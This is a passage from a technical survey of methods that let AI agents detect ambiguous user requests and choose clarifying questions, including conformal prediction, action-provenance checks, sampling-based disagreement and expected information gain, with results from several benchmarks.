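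Suppose an agent that tidies folders has nine past cases, in which the model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.62, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10 to the correct reading. The developer tolerates failure in 20% of cases, so k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, and the cut-off is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

Suppose a user says "delete the old reports." The model gives 0.50 to deleting by date, 0.38 to deleting replaced drafts, 0.08 to deleting reports from closed projects, and 0.04 to something else. The first two are above the cut-off, so the agent asks the user to choose between them. If the user meant closed projects, the agent doesn't offer the right option, which is one of the failures the developer agreed to tolerate. If the model instead gave 0.80 to date and 0.12 to drafts, the agent would delete by date without asking.

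The guarantee holds because the new request's score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted, provided the request is drawn in the same way as the nine old ones. The score therefore lands in the lowest eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the correct option stays within the cut-off.

The agent asks more questions when the developer sets a lower tolerance for error. With a tolerance of 10%, k is 9 and the cut-off falls to 0.10, so the agent would also ask in the case with 0.80 on date and 0.12 on drafts. With a tolerance of 5%, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the agent would have to keep every option and always ask. A strict guarantee therefore needs more past cases. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They also tightened the calculation so that, with 99% probability, the guarantee holds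 for the particular 400 cases they drew.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee's main attraction is that it holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was oddly biased toward options D and E, the system still met its 85% target in a kitchen task by asking for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

But the guarantee doesn't limit needless questions, since an agent that kept every option and asked about every request would satisfy it. It is also an average over all requests, so an agent could reach 85% overall by getting nearly all the clear requests right and many of the unclear ones wrong. And it doesn't distinguish ambiguity in the request from gaps in the model's knowledge. If there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, the robot may ask which one to microwave because it can't tell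 which the user wants, or because the model doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave.

The most important condition is that new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. An agent calibrated on requests about office folders has no guarantee when a programmer asks it to clean up a code repository, and nobody can tell from the cut-off that the kind of request has changed. This seems the hardest condition to meet in practice, because people use general assistants for whatever comes up. Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer correctly and that the written description of the scene includes the relevant objects.

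Under these conditions, KnowNo met its target. In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, the robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. Without help, it planned correctly in 41%. A simpler method, which adds up the most likely options until their total probability passes a threshold, also reached 76% but asked for help at 72% of steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo. KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, which is a high rate given that about a quarter of its plans were wrong. In simulation, a rival system in which the model labeled itself "certain" or "uncertain" sometimes did well, but users could not adjust it to ask more questions and make fewer mistakes.

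*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies a similar calculation to chatbots. A language model rates how ambiguous a question is, and calibration determines how low the rating must fall before the chatbot answers. The chatbot asks more questions as the required probability of having asked enough rises. This kind of cut-off also treats harmless and disastrous mistakes alike.

### Tracing the planned action back to the request

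An agent about to act can check its command, which is more concrete than a request or a probability. The command specifies a tool and values for the tool's fields, and the agent can check where each of them came from. ProvenanceGuard, a system built by She and colleagues, does this before any action that would change something, such as sending money or editing a file. A language model makes three checks in turn, and if any fails, the system blocks the action so that the agent can ask the user.

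The first check is whether the tool suits the task. If the user says to request $30 from Daniel and the agent selects a tool that sends money, the action fails this check. The second check is whether each value can be traced to the request or to earlier results. An amount of $300 would fail because the user said $30. The value doesn't have to appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the agent can justify a payment of $1,700. The last check is whether the request and its context support only one action. The model answers this without seeing the agent's planned action, so that it doesn't just find reasons to approve it.

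Suppose the agent calls a tool that deletes every report in the shared folder from before January 1, 2024. Nobody mentioned that date, so the second check should fail. If the agent instead names the files to delete, those names appear in the folder, so the second check may pass. The third check should then catch the problem, because deleting the replaced drafts would fit the request equally well.

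She and colleagues compared this system with two single prompts. One asked whether the action was misaligned (departed from the user's intent), and the other described all three checks. They used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench supplied 148 misaligned runs, mostly with underspecified requests, and 34 sound ones. WorkBench supplied 62 misaligned runs and 326 successful ones. The figures are averages over 11 models.

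| Method | Missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Sound runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | Missed, WorkBench | Successful runs stopped, WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 44.3% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| Checks in one prompt | 14.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% | 36.8% |
| Checks in separate stages | 2.1% | 14.5% | 18.7% | 13.0% |

The fall from 44.3% to 2.1% is the strongest result for any detector in this section, and it didn't come from stopping every run. Needless stops on Agent-SafetyBench rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, though with only 34 sound runs the test could easily have missed a real increase. On WorkBench, the staged system stopped far fewer successful runs than direct judgment did. Some of those runs began with underspecified requests, so not every stop was needless.

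The benefit was less clear for strong models. On WorkBench, GPT-5 missed 7.4% of misaligned runs with the staged system and 2.3% when it judged them directly, but the staged system stopped 13.2% of successful runs, compared with 45.2% for direct judgment. A user might well accept that tradeoff for routine office work but not for bank transfers. The staged system also cost more, at about 1.1 cents per case on four commercial models versus 0.3 cents for direct judgment. The runs averaged only about two steps, so the staged system's performance on long tasks is unknown.

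Tracing works best when the missing information is a value for one of the tool's fields. It can't check text the agent has to compose, such as the body of an email, because that text has no source to trace. It would probably also miss many unstated constraints, because an agent can trace every value in a command and still break a rule nobody mentioned. The system also starts from the agent's own plan, so a mistaken plan can make a wrong action look justified.

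## Sampling different interpretations

Most of the checks described so far can warn an agent that a request is unclear without listing what the user might have meant. The agent can get such a list by sampling. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so running it several times on the same request gives different outputs. If the outputs differ in substance, the request may have several readings, and the share of samples with each reading gives the agent a rough estimate of how likely that reading is.

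The agent can sample finished solutions and group those that do the same thing. For the shared folder, it could write ten deletion commands and, without running them, compare the lists of files they would delete. Or it can sample statements of intent, such as "the user means drafts that a later version replaced". Comparing solutions reveals the ambiguities that affect the result, but solutions can also differ because the model made a mistake. Statements of intent avoid those mistakes, but may differ in ways that don't matter.

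### Comparing finished programs

Finished solutions are easiest to compare in programming, because a computer can check whether two programs behave alike. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this to decide when to ask:

1. A language model writes a few test inputs for the requested function. Simple rules then produce more, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list.
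2. The model writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them all on the test inputs.
3. If every program returns the same outputs, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs.
4. The model compares one program from each group, works out why they differ, and writes questions for the user.
5. The system adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

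For a request to sort a list, ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks about every request, asked five questions. One was which programming language to use, although the request already contained a line of Python.

With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as ambiguous. After ten people answered its questions, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer. But these people could see tests of what the program should return, so they knew the intended behavior more precisely than most users would. The gains also depended on worked examples in the prompts. With simulated users, GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8% with three examples, but only to 68.6% with none.

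ClarifyGPT isn't suited to programs that take files or images as input, and it may struggle with programs that return no value, so it can't be used for many agent tasks.

### Simulating the user's answer

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) samples possible user intentions instead of solutions. Its method, intent simulation, has the model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user. A smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the ambiguity score.

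For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model generated a clarifying question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated answers, 80% were awards won and 20% were nominations, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. Simulating these answers didn't require the number of awards Houston won, so lacking that information couldn't inflate the score.

The results were modest. When Zhang and Choi let intent simulation clarify only 10% of requests, it captured between 6% and 24% of the benefit of clarifying every request, across six combinations of model and task. Random selection would capture 10%. In four of the six combinations, intent simulation had the best AUROC for finding requests that clarification would help, but the scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. Zhang and Choi blame the small number of samples, since ten answers can produce only a few different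 entropies and many requests tie. The score also covers only what the one question asks about, so a poorly chosen question can leave a serious gap in the request undetected.

### Separating an unclear request from an unsure model

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, combined statements of intent with finished answers. One model writes several clarifications of the request, such as "'This country' refers to the US." Another answers each clarified version ten times. Then

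disagreement due to the request = H(all answers pooled) − average H(answers to each clarified version),

where H is entropy. What remains after clarification, the average on the right, is roughly the model's own uncertainty.

Suppose the two films are equally likely in the earlier question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. If the model always names Holloway for the 1967 film and Johansson for the 2016 film, the pooled answers have one bit of entropy and the answers to each clarified version have none, so the whole bit comes from the ambiguity of the request. For the question about Finnish football in 1987, any clarifications would only reword it, and the model might split its answers evenly between the same two clubs each time. The pooled answers again have one bit of entropy, but the answers to each clarified version also average one bit, so none of the entropy comes from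 the ambiguity of the request.

On 200 questions from AmbigQA, this score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy, which groups answers to the original question by meaning and doesn't separate the two sources, reached 0.55. When Hou and colleagues replaced the model's clarifications with ones written by human annotators, the score's AUROC rose to 0.90. So the score works well when the agent has the right list of readings, and the main difficulty is producing that list.

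### Pooling answers from several models

The models in those experiments are long out of date, but newer systems still use disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) collect one answer from each of five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, cluster the similar ones, and compute the entropy of the clusters. They treat the request as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45.

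That threshold uses natural logarithms, which make entropies about 30% smaller than in bits. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.50, the lowest nonzero value possible with five answers. The entropy test therefore checks whether all five models agree.

A separate model also judges whether the request lacks essential information. If this judge and the entropy test disagree, another model decides. The first two disagreed on 52% of the 10,000 training requests, about as often as two coin tosses would. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates across all 10,000 add up to at least 52%.

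Running this pipeline on every request would take a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues use it to label training data for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which then decides in a single call whether to ask. The table shows how often each method correctly decided whether a request needed clarification. ClariLM-test contains machine-written queries, IN3 contains vague task instructions, and CLAMBER covers a broad range of questions. The figures for always asking are the share of requests in each dataset that need clarification.

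| Method | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one of the five models | 76.9% | 84.3% | 57.8% |
| CLAIM's full pipeline | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| ClariLM, an earlier trained model | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |
| CLAIM's trained model | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

CLAIM's trained model performs about as well as ClariLM, with about 10,000 training examples instead of 120,000. But it is slightly less accurate on IN3 than always asking, and its 65% on CLAMBER is not much better than guessing. The case for pooling models is weaker still, since Qwen3-32B alone beat the full pipeline on ClariLM-test and came close on the other benchmarks. When trained on labels from the entropy test alone, the small model scored 48.6% on CLAMBER, no better than guessing.

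### When every sample makes the same assumption

All the methods that compare answers rely on unclear requests producing disagreement. This is true on average. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements make code less consistent, both between models and between samples from one model. But a model can interpret an unclear request the same way every time.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call this semantic collapse. One of their tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests expected the largest integer. Because the programs agreed with each other, comparing them would not have revealed the problem. On deliberately underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of simple Python problems,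 all ten sampled programs behaved alike on 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of underspecification.

Richter and Papadakis then reran the ClarifyGPT procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the initial samples agreed on a wrong program, so the user received it without being asked any questions.

| Underspecified tasks | Correct without questions | Correct with questions | Correct with original description | Wrong, no question asked |
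|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

The MBPP rows suggest that this way of detecting gaps works poorly. The LiveCodeBench row is weaker evidence about clarification. GPT-4.1-mini did almost as badly there with the original descriptions, mostly because the problems are hard.

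*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) emphasizes another of these results, that agreement on wrong programs rose to between 37% and 77% of MBPP tasks after one round of questions. The share of correct programs also rose in every row, so this result doesn't show that asking did harm. The procedure stops only when all the samples agree, so every task it fails must end in agreement on a wrong program. Both papers make the more useful point that the questions come from differences between the samples. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the agent will ask about empty lists.

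One remedy is to take more samples. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini agreed on a wrong program in 19.6% of cases with five samples, 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. If k samples all agree, the agent can be 95% confident that the next one has less than a 1% chance of differing when

k ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.

Running MBPP's 378 tasks once on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $391 with about 300 samples per task, compared with $13 with ten samples per task. The guarantee is also limited to interpretations that the model would sometimes produce.

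Another remedy is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. On MBPP, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced agreement on wrong programs from 15.1% to 10.3% without extra compute.

Different models may also make different assumptions. Yang and colleagues compared repeated samples from one model with single samples from several models. On IN3, where 88% of requests need clarification, disagreements within one model flagged 34% of requests, while disagreements between models flagged 73%. On CLAMBER, where half need it, the figures were 31% and 61%. These rates don't show whether the extra flags fell on the right requests. On CLAMBER, some of the multi-model flags must have been false alarms, because they covered more than half of the requests.

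Changing the form of the output might also help. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, a model translated each of 64 medical-device requirements into formal logic five times, and 12 of the requirements produced more than one distinct version. Writing in logic may force a model to commit to details that a program can leave to defaults, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the same requirements would have produced differing programs.

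Finally, the agent can use the model's stated confidence instead of comparing samples. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that consistency and word probabilities tend to make a model look sure of its answer to an ambiguous question, while the confidence that some models state in words is a better guide. This is a good reason to also check the request directly when using any sampling method.

### When samples differ for the wrong reasons

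Samples can also differ when the request is clear. If one of ten programs has a bug, ClarifyGPT detects different outputs and may ask the user a question unrelated to the bug.

The remedy with the best evidence is Hou and colleagues' formula, which subtracts the disagreement that remains after clarification. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) also supports separating ambiguity from other sources of uncertainty. In its experiments, uncertainty scores predicted a model's wrong answers better on unambiguous questions. Giving the predictor information about which questions were ambiguous improved its results, even on datasets that were supposed to contain no ambiguity.

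Differences in wording also cause false disagreement. "December 2017" and "The world's population reached 7 billion in December 2017" give the same answer, but a system that compares text would count two answers and overestimate the entropy. For code, running the programs and comparing their outputs avoids this. For text, Zhang and Choi group answers with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hou and colleagues report that a large language model groups answers better, though they give no figures for the difference.

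However, grouping can merge answers that should stay separate. Zhang and Choi merge two answers if either one follows from the other, or if a third answer links them. Suppose the model asks what kind of trunk the user means, and the simulated answers include the trunk of a car, a wooden chest, and "something you store things in". The vague answer follows from both of the specific ones, so it could put all three in one group and hide the ambiguity.

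Even perfect grouping doesn't help when a clear request has many good answers. If a user asks five models for gift ideas for a ten-year-old who likes chess, the models will probably give five different lists. *Why Don't You Know?* found that questions with several correct answers produce higher uncertainty scores even when the model answers them correctly.

### Interpretations the model never samples

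In the earlier example of conformal prediction, the model gave a probability of 0.08 to the reading in which "old reports" means reports from closed projects. If each sample has an 8% chance of following that reading, all ten samples will miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. If one sample follows it and the other nine agree with each other, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, which is below many thresholds even though the user could still lose an irreplaceable report.

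When Zhang and Choi weighted each reading of an ambiguous question by how often people meant it, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. When they counted every reading equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. Clarification therefore helps people with unusual intentions much more than it helps typical users, so a benchmark made up of typical users understates its value.

The agent itself can also count readings equally. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give the same weight to every sampled solution that fits the request, because the model's preferences may not match the user's. This keeps the agent from discounting an unusual reading it has sampled, but doesn't help if it never sampled that reading.

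Asking the model for a list of different readings seems more promising than repeating the same prompt, because each new item has to differ from the ones before. Hou and colleagues picked one valid answer to each ambiguous question as the user's target, and found that the model's answers included it more often as the number of clarifications grew. An agent about to delete files could also prompt the model specifically for readings under which the deletion would be a disaster.

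## Writing questions and scoring how far each narrows the interpretations

Once an agent has a list of interpretations, it needs a question whose answer will tell them apart. In most methods in this section, a language model proposes several questions, then the agent scores each one and asks the best one.

### Where candidate questions come from

The simplest approach is to show the model the request and ask for the most informative question, or for several. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) note that models often write sensible single questions this way but have trouble adapting later questions to earlier answers. One remedy they consider is to show the model the current list of interpretations and ask for questions that split it into roughly equal parts. However, these questions may fit the list too closely and miss interpretations it leaves out.

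The model can also name the type of gap before it writes anything. In *Clarifying Ambiguities*, Tang and colleagues use three types, each of which also serves as an instruction. "Semantic" means the query has several meanings, "specify" that it is too broad, and "generalize" that it is too narrow. For the earlier search "mirror effect in small room", a model that picks "specify" might ask where the mirrors will go, while one that picks "generalize" might offer decorating tips. A model that isn't prompted to consider a broader need would probably keep asking about mirrors.

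A yes-or-no question is easy to answer, a multiple-choice question offers more options, and an open question lets the user say anything. In programming, a question can also be a test case. One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [4, 3, 5], or drop every number that repeats and return [3]. The agent can ask what the function should return for that list, or ask the user to confirm that [3] is right. It can then run every candidate program on the list and discard those whose output conflicts with the user's answer.

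### Expected information gain

A good question leaves the agent with less uncertainty. The agent can't know in advance how much less, because that depends on the answer, so it averages over the possible answers. The expected information gain of a question q is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(interpretations) − Σ P(a) × H(interpretations, given answer a),

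where the sum runs over the possible answers a. Statisticians have used this measure to choose experiments since Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to calculate:

EIG(q) = H(answers) − average H(answers, given the interpretation).

The two forms are equal because learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the interpretation by as much as learning the interpretation would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The term on the right is the uncertainty about the user's answer that would remain if the agent knew what the user meant. If every interpretation determines the answer, that term is zero and the score is the entropy of the answers.

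Now suppose that there are N equally likely interpretations and that nₐ of them lead to answer a. The entropy before the question is log₂ N. Answer a comes up with probability nₐ/N and leaves nₐ interpretations, with an entropy of log₂ nₐ. So

EIG(q) = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ = −Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ (nₐ/N).

To score a question, the agent therefore only has to count how many interpretations go with each answer. The score is highest when every answer goes with the same number of interpretations, so a good yes-or-no question splits the list in half. With n possible answers, the score can't exceed log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two answers and two bits for four.

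#### Searching a list

In an example adapted from Kobalczyk and colleagues, a user asks for a function to search for an item in a list. The model writes four programs, which the agent treats as equally likely to be what the user wants. For each program, the table shows how a user who wanted it would answer three questions.

| What the program returns | Should it return only true or false? | What if the item occurs twice? | What if it is absent? |
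|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Yes | True | False |
| First index, or None | No | First index | None |
| First index, or an error | No | First index | Error |
| All indices | No | Both indices | Empty list |
| **Expected information gain** | **0.81 bits** | **1.5 bits** | **2 bits** |

The entropy at the start is log₂ 4, or two bits. If the agent asks whether the function should return only true or false, a yes leaves one program, but three times out of four the user says no and three programs remain. The average entropy afterwards is ¾ × log₂ 3, about 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits. Asking about an item that occurs twice leaves two programs half the time and one program otherwise, so the average remaining entropy is half a bit. Each of the four programs treats an absent item differently, so asking about one always identifies the right program.

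A user who says the function should return "None" when the item is missing has also ruled out a function that returns only true or false, so the agent doesn't need to settle the return type separately. The result is still a little surprising, because the return type seems more basic than what happens when the item is missing.

#### When an interpretation doesn't fix the answer

An unpredictable answer isn't necessarily informative. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions in which the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits would remain if the agent knew who the person was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as unpredictable,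 with an entropy of 0.89 bits. But knowing that the person is Steve Irwin hardly helps to predict the answer, so 0.88 bits would remain and the question gains only 0.01. An agent that scored questions only by how evenly the expected answers divide would rate the two about equally.

### Active Task Disambiguation

To use EIG with a language model, the agent has to estimate it from samples. Kobalczyk and colleagues call their procedure active task disambiguation:

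1. Sample N solutions that fit the request and everything the user has said so far.
2. Have the model write M candidate questions.
3. For each question, work out the answer that each sampled solution implies. The model can do this itself, or a program can do it by running code.
4. Group the solutions by answer and compute each question's EIG, minus a cost for asking.
5. Ask the question with the highest result.
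6. Add the answer to the request as a new requirement, and repeat.

The procedure is based on the idea that models are better at producing solutions than at thinking up a question that would distinguish between them. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest that this is because training text contains relatively few clarifying questions. The procedure uses more model calls than asking the model for a question directly, but they argue that a user's time is worth more than the extra computation.

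#### Guessing animals

The researchers first tested the procedure on 20 Questions, shortened to ten rounds, with 15 animals as the hidden targets and GPT-4o-mini answering the questions. In each round, the guessing model sampled 20 animals and wrote five questions. To measure progress, they had the model make a ranked list of ten animals. Scores ranged from 10 for a target at the top of the list to 0 for one missing from it. The table shows average scores after ten questions.

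| Guessing model | Writes one question | Picks from five questions | Highest EIG, equal weights | Highest EIG, model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

EIG with equal weights did best with every model. Its advantage over letting the model pick from the same number of questions was large for GPT-3.5-turbo but only 0.2 points for GPT-4o-mini. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the stronger model needs the calculation less. That is true if the model can compare several questions, but the calculation improved both models' scores by 1.3 points over asking a single unaided question.

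Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities worked worse than not calculating EIG at all for two of the three models. Choudhury and colleagues also found that models put far too much probability on a few possibilities, and they also give every remaining candidate the same weight. The choice of weights can determine whether the agent asks about an unusual reading. Suppose "old reports" has three readings, and the agent could ask, "Do you mean reports from closed projects?" With equal weights, the question's expected gain is 0.92 bits. If the agent gives that reading a probability of 8%, the gain falls to 0.40 bits, and the agent will probably ask about something else.

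But equal weights also suit this test, since many of the targets were animals that few people would name first, like the pangolin and the emperor scorpion. Real users choose the common reading more often than the rare ones. It seems wasteful for an agent to ignore good evidence of what a user wants, such as the user's earlier choices.

Asking the model for a "diverse and representative" set of animals produced samples that separated questions better. With ten samples, the average EIG over 330 questions rose from 0.46 to 0.57. With 30 samples, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, so asking for variety helps mostly when there are few samples. The model also kept suggesting animals that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as answers accumulated. Having it check each animal against the answers and replace any that conflicted improved the final rankings.

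#### Choosing test cases

The other experiment used 48 problems from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, a harder set of programming problems. The agent asked four questions, each about a test case. In yes-or-no tests, it proposed an input and an output for the user to confirm or reject, and in open tests, it gave an input and asked for the output. The table shows the share of the model's programs that passed the benchmark's hidden tests after the questions.

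| Model and benchmark | Yes/no tests, unaided | Yes/no tests, highest EIG | Open tests, unaided | Open tests, highest EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

How much a model gains from EIG seems to depend on how hard the task is for it. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that EIG helps stronger models less, and on HumanEval the gain on yes-or-no tests does fall from 14.8 points to 1.9. But on APPS, GPT-4o-mini gained more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, about 12 points from either form of test. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini solved only about 35% of the APPS problems before asking anything, against about 70% of the HumanEval problems, so it had more room to improve on APPS.

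These results are limited evidence about resolving unclear requests. The "user" was the benchmark's correct program, which never makes a mistake. A test case also removes buggy programs, not just those that misread the request, so some of the improvement would appear even if every request were clear, as Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between ways of choosing tests is still fair, because all of them had the same advantages.

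Choudhury and colleagues found a larger effect with a similar method. It raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points across various models and kinds of target, compared with directly prompting the model for questions, and never lowered the rate. Their full procedure also filters the candidates after every answer, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing better questions.

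### How well models choose without the calculation

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024. If newer models chose good questions on their own, there would be little reason to calculate how far each question narrows the interpretations.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The model has to choose a question from a list, and the right choice is to ask how many eggs she started with. In EIG terms, this is the question that leaves no entropy, whatever the answer.

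The best models chose the right question for more than 90% of school math problems. They did much worse on logic problems, with rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and on planning problems about stacking blocks. The best scores were 49.9% on logic, by OpenAI's o1-preview, and 47.3% on planning, by an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A simple search program that worked through up to ten steps of reasoning found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

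When Li and colleagues counted only the problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, accuracy on logic hardly changed, so the models' failures on those problems were not due to the difficulty of the logic. On planning, the best score rose only to about 54%. Working out an answer and working out what is missing appear to be partly separate skills, which supports the main assumption behind active task disambiguation. However, the models had to choose from long lists of questions, averaging 38 options for logic and 46 for planning, and a user's request rarely calls for a choice among so many.

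The tests behind those figures ended in March 2025. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on logic problems that lack several facts. When models had to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, none was exactly right on more than 40% of problems with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. A model that named one fact too many got no credit, but scores were also low on a measure that gives partial credit.

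Models do better when they can ask one question at a time. If a model's first question uncovered none of the facts it needed but its second uncovered one, it ended up with enough information about as often as a model that started well. The difference was at most five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. A model can therefore recover from a poor first question, although a real user has still spent time answering it.

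Huang and colleagues also had models play 20 Questions with any questions they liked. The models quickly eliminated most of the candidates, then had trouble separating the similar ones remaining. The animal experiment shows a similar pattern. With its own questions, GPT-4o-mini was 0.3 points behind EIG after one round and about level after two and three. It fell further behind in the fourth round and trailed by 1.2 points by the eighth. If this holds for newer models, an agent could save computation by asking an obvious first question unaided and calculating EIG once only a few close interpretations remain.

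There is some evidence that EIG matches what people mean by an informative question. Shown 200 pairs of questions without their scores, people preferred the one with higher EIG in 76.5% of pairs, and in 86.5% when they were highly confident. Models that asked questions with higher EIG also tended to identify the target more often. But models with equally informative questions still differed considerably in how often they got the right answer. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished conversation, only some could name the target, so a model also has to interpret the replies correctly to benefit from asking good questions.

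### Scoring by usefulness

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) score a question by how useful its answer is likely to be, instead of by EIG. In their example, someone asks a forum for help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. A reader could ask which version of Ubuntu the person has, what make of wifi card they have, or whether they are running Ubuntu 14.10 with a specific kernel and processor type.

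The question about the exact setup is poor because, if one user in fifty has that setup, the answer is almost certainly no and the question gains only 0.14 bits. The question about the wifi card has many possible answers and could score well on EIG if the agent's interpretations included hardware details, but no answer would help with environment variables. An informative question wastes the user's time if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does, which is the main reason to look beyond EIG when deciding whether to ask.

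Rao and Daumé rank questions by a version of the expected value of perfect information:

value(q) = Σ P(a) × U(post with answer a added),

where U measures how complete the post would be with the answer in it. The usual definition also subtracts the value of going ahead without the answer, but that is the same for every question and doesn't affect the ranking.

For each post, the system finds the ten most similar posts, including the post itself, and uses the questions readers asked about them as candidates. It takes the possible answers from the edits and replies that followed. Neural networks trained on about 77,000 posts, with their questions and answers, estimate how likely and how useful each answer is.

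To evaluate the rankings, Rao and Daumé had ten technical experts choose the best of the ten questions for each of 500 posts, with two experts per post. The system's top question was among the experts' choices for 27.7% of posts, compared with 17.5% for random ranking and 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but not the explicit formula. However, the ten candidates included the question that a reader had actually asked about the post. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the neural networks were statistically indistinguishable. The formula is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it helped.

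The weak result may be partly because the network learned a stand-in for usefulness. It learned to score the answer that actually followed a post high and the rest low, even though many of the rest would have been useful too. The two experts also rarely agreed on a single best question, but for about 85% of posts they both accepted at least three of the same questions as reasonable, so an agent may not need to find the best one.

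#### Learning from hindsight

Scoring questions at the time of asking is slow, so a developer can instead score them in advance and train a model to write questions that would score well. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) did this for people on the book site Goodreads trying to find a book they half remembered. During training, the system was given the right book. It tried questions on a simulated user and kept those whose answers moved the right book into the top ten search results or up by at least ten places. A small language model then learned to write such questions when given the conversation and the top search results.

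This measures something slightly different from EIG, which averages over the agent's beliefs about what the user wants. If those beliefs are badly wrong, EIG will be wrong too. Chi and colleagues could check whether a question actually brought the system closer to the right book.

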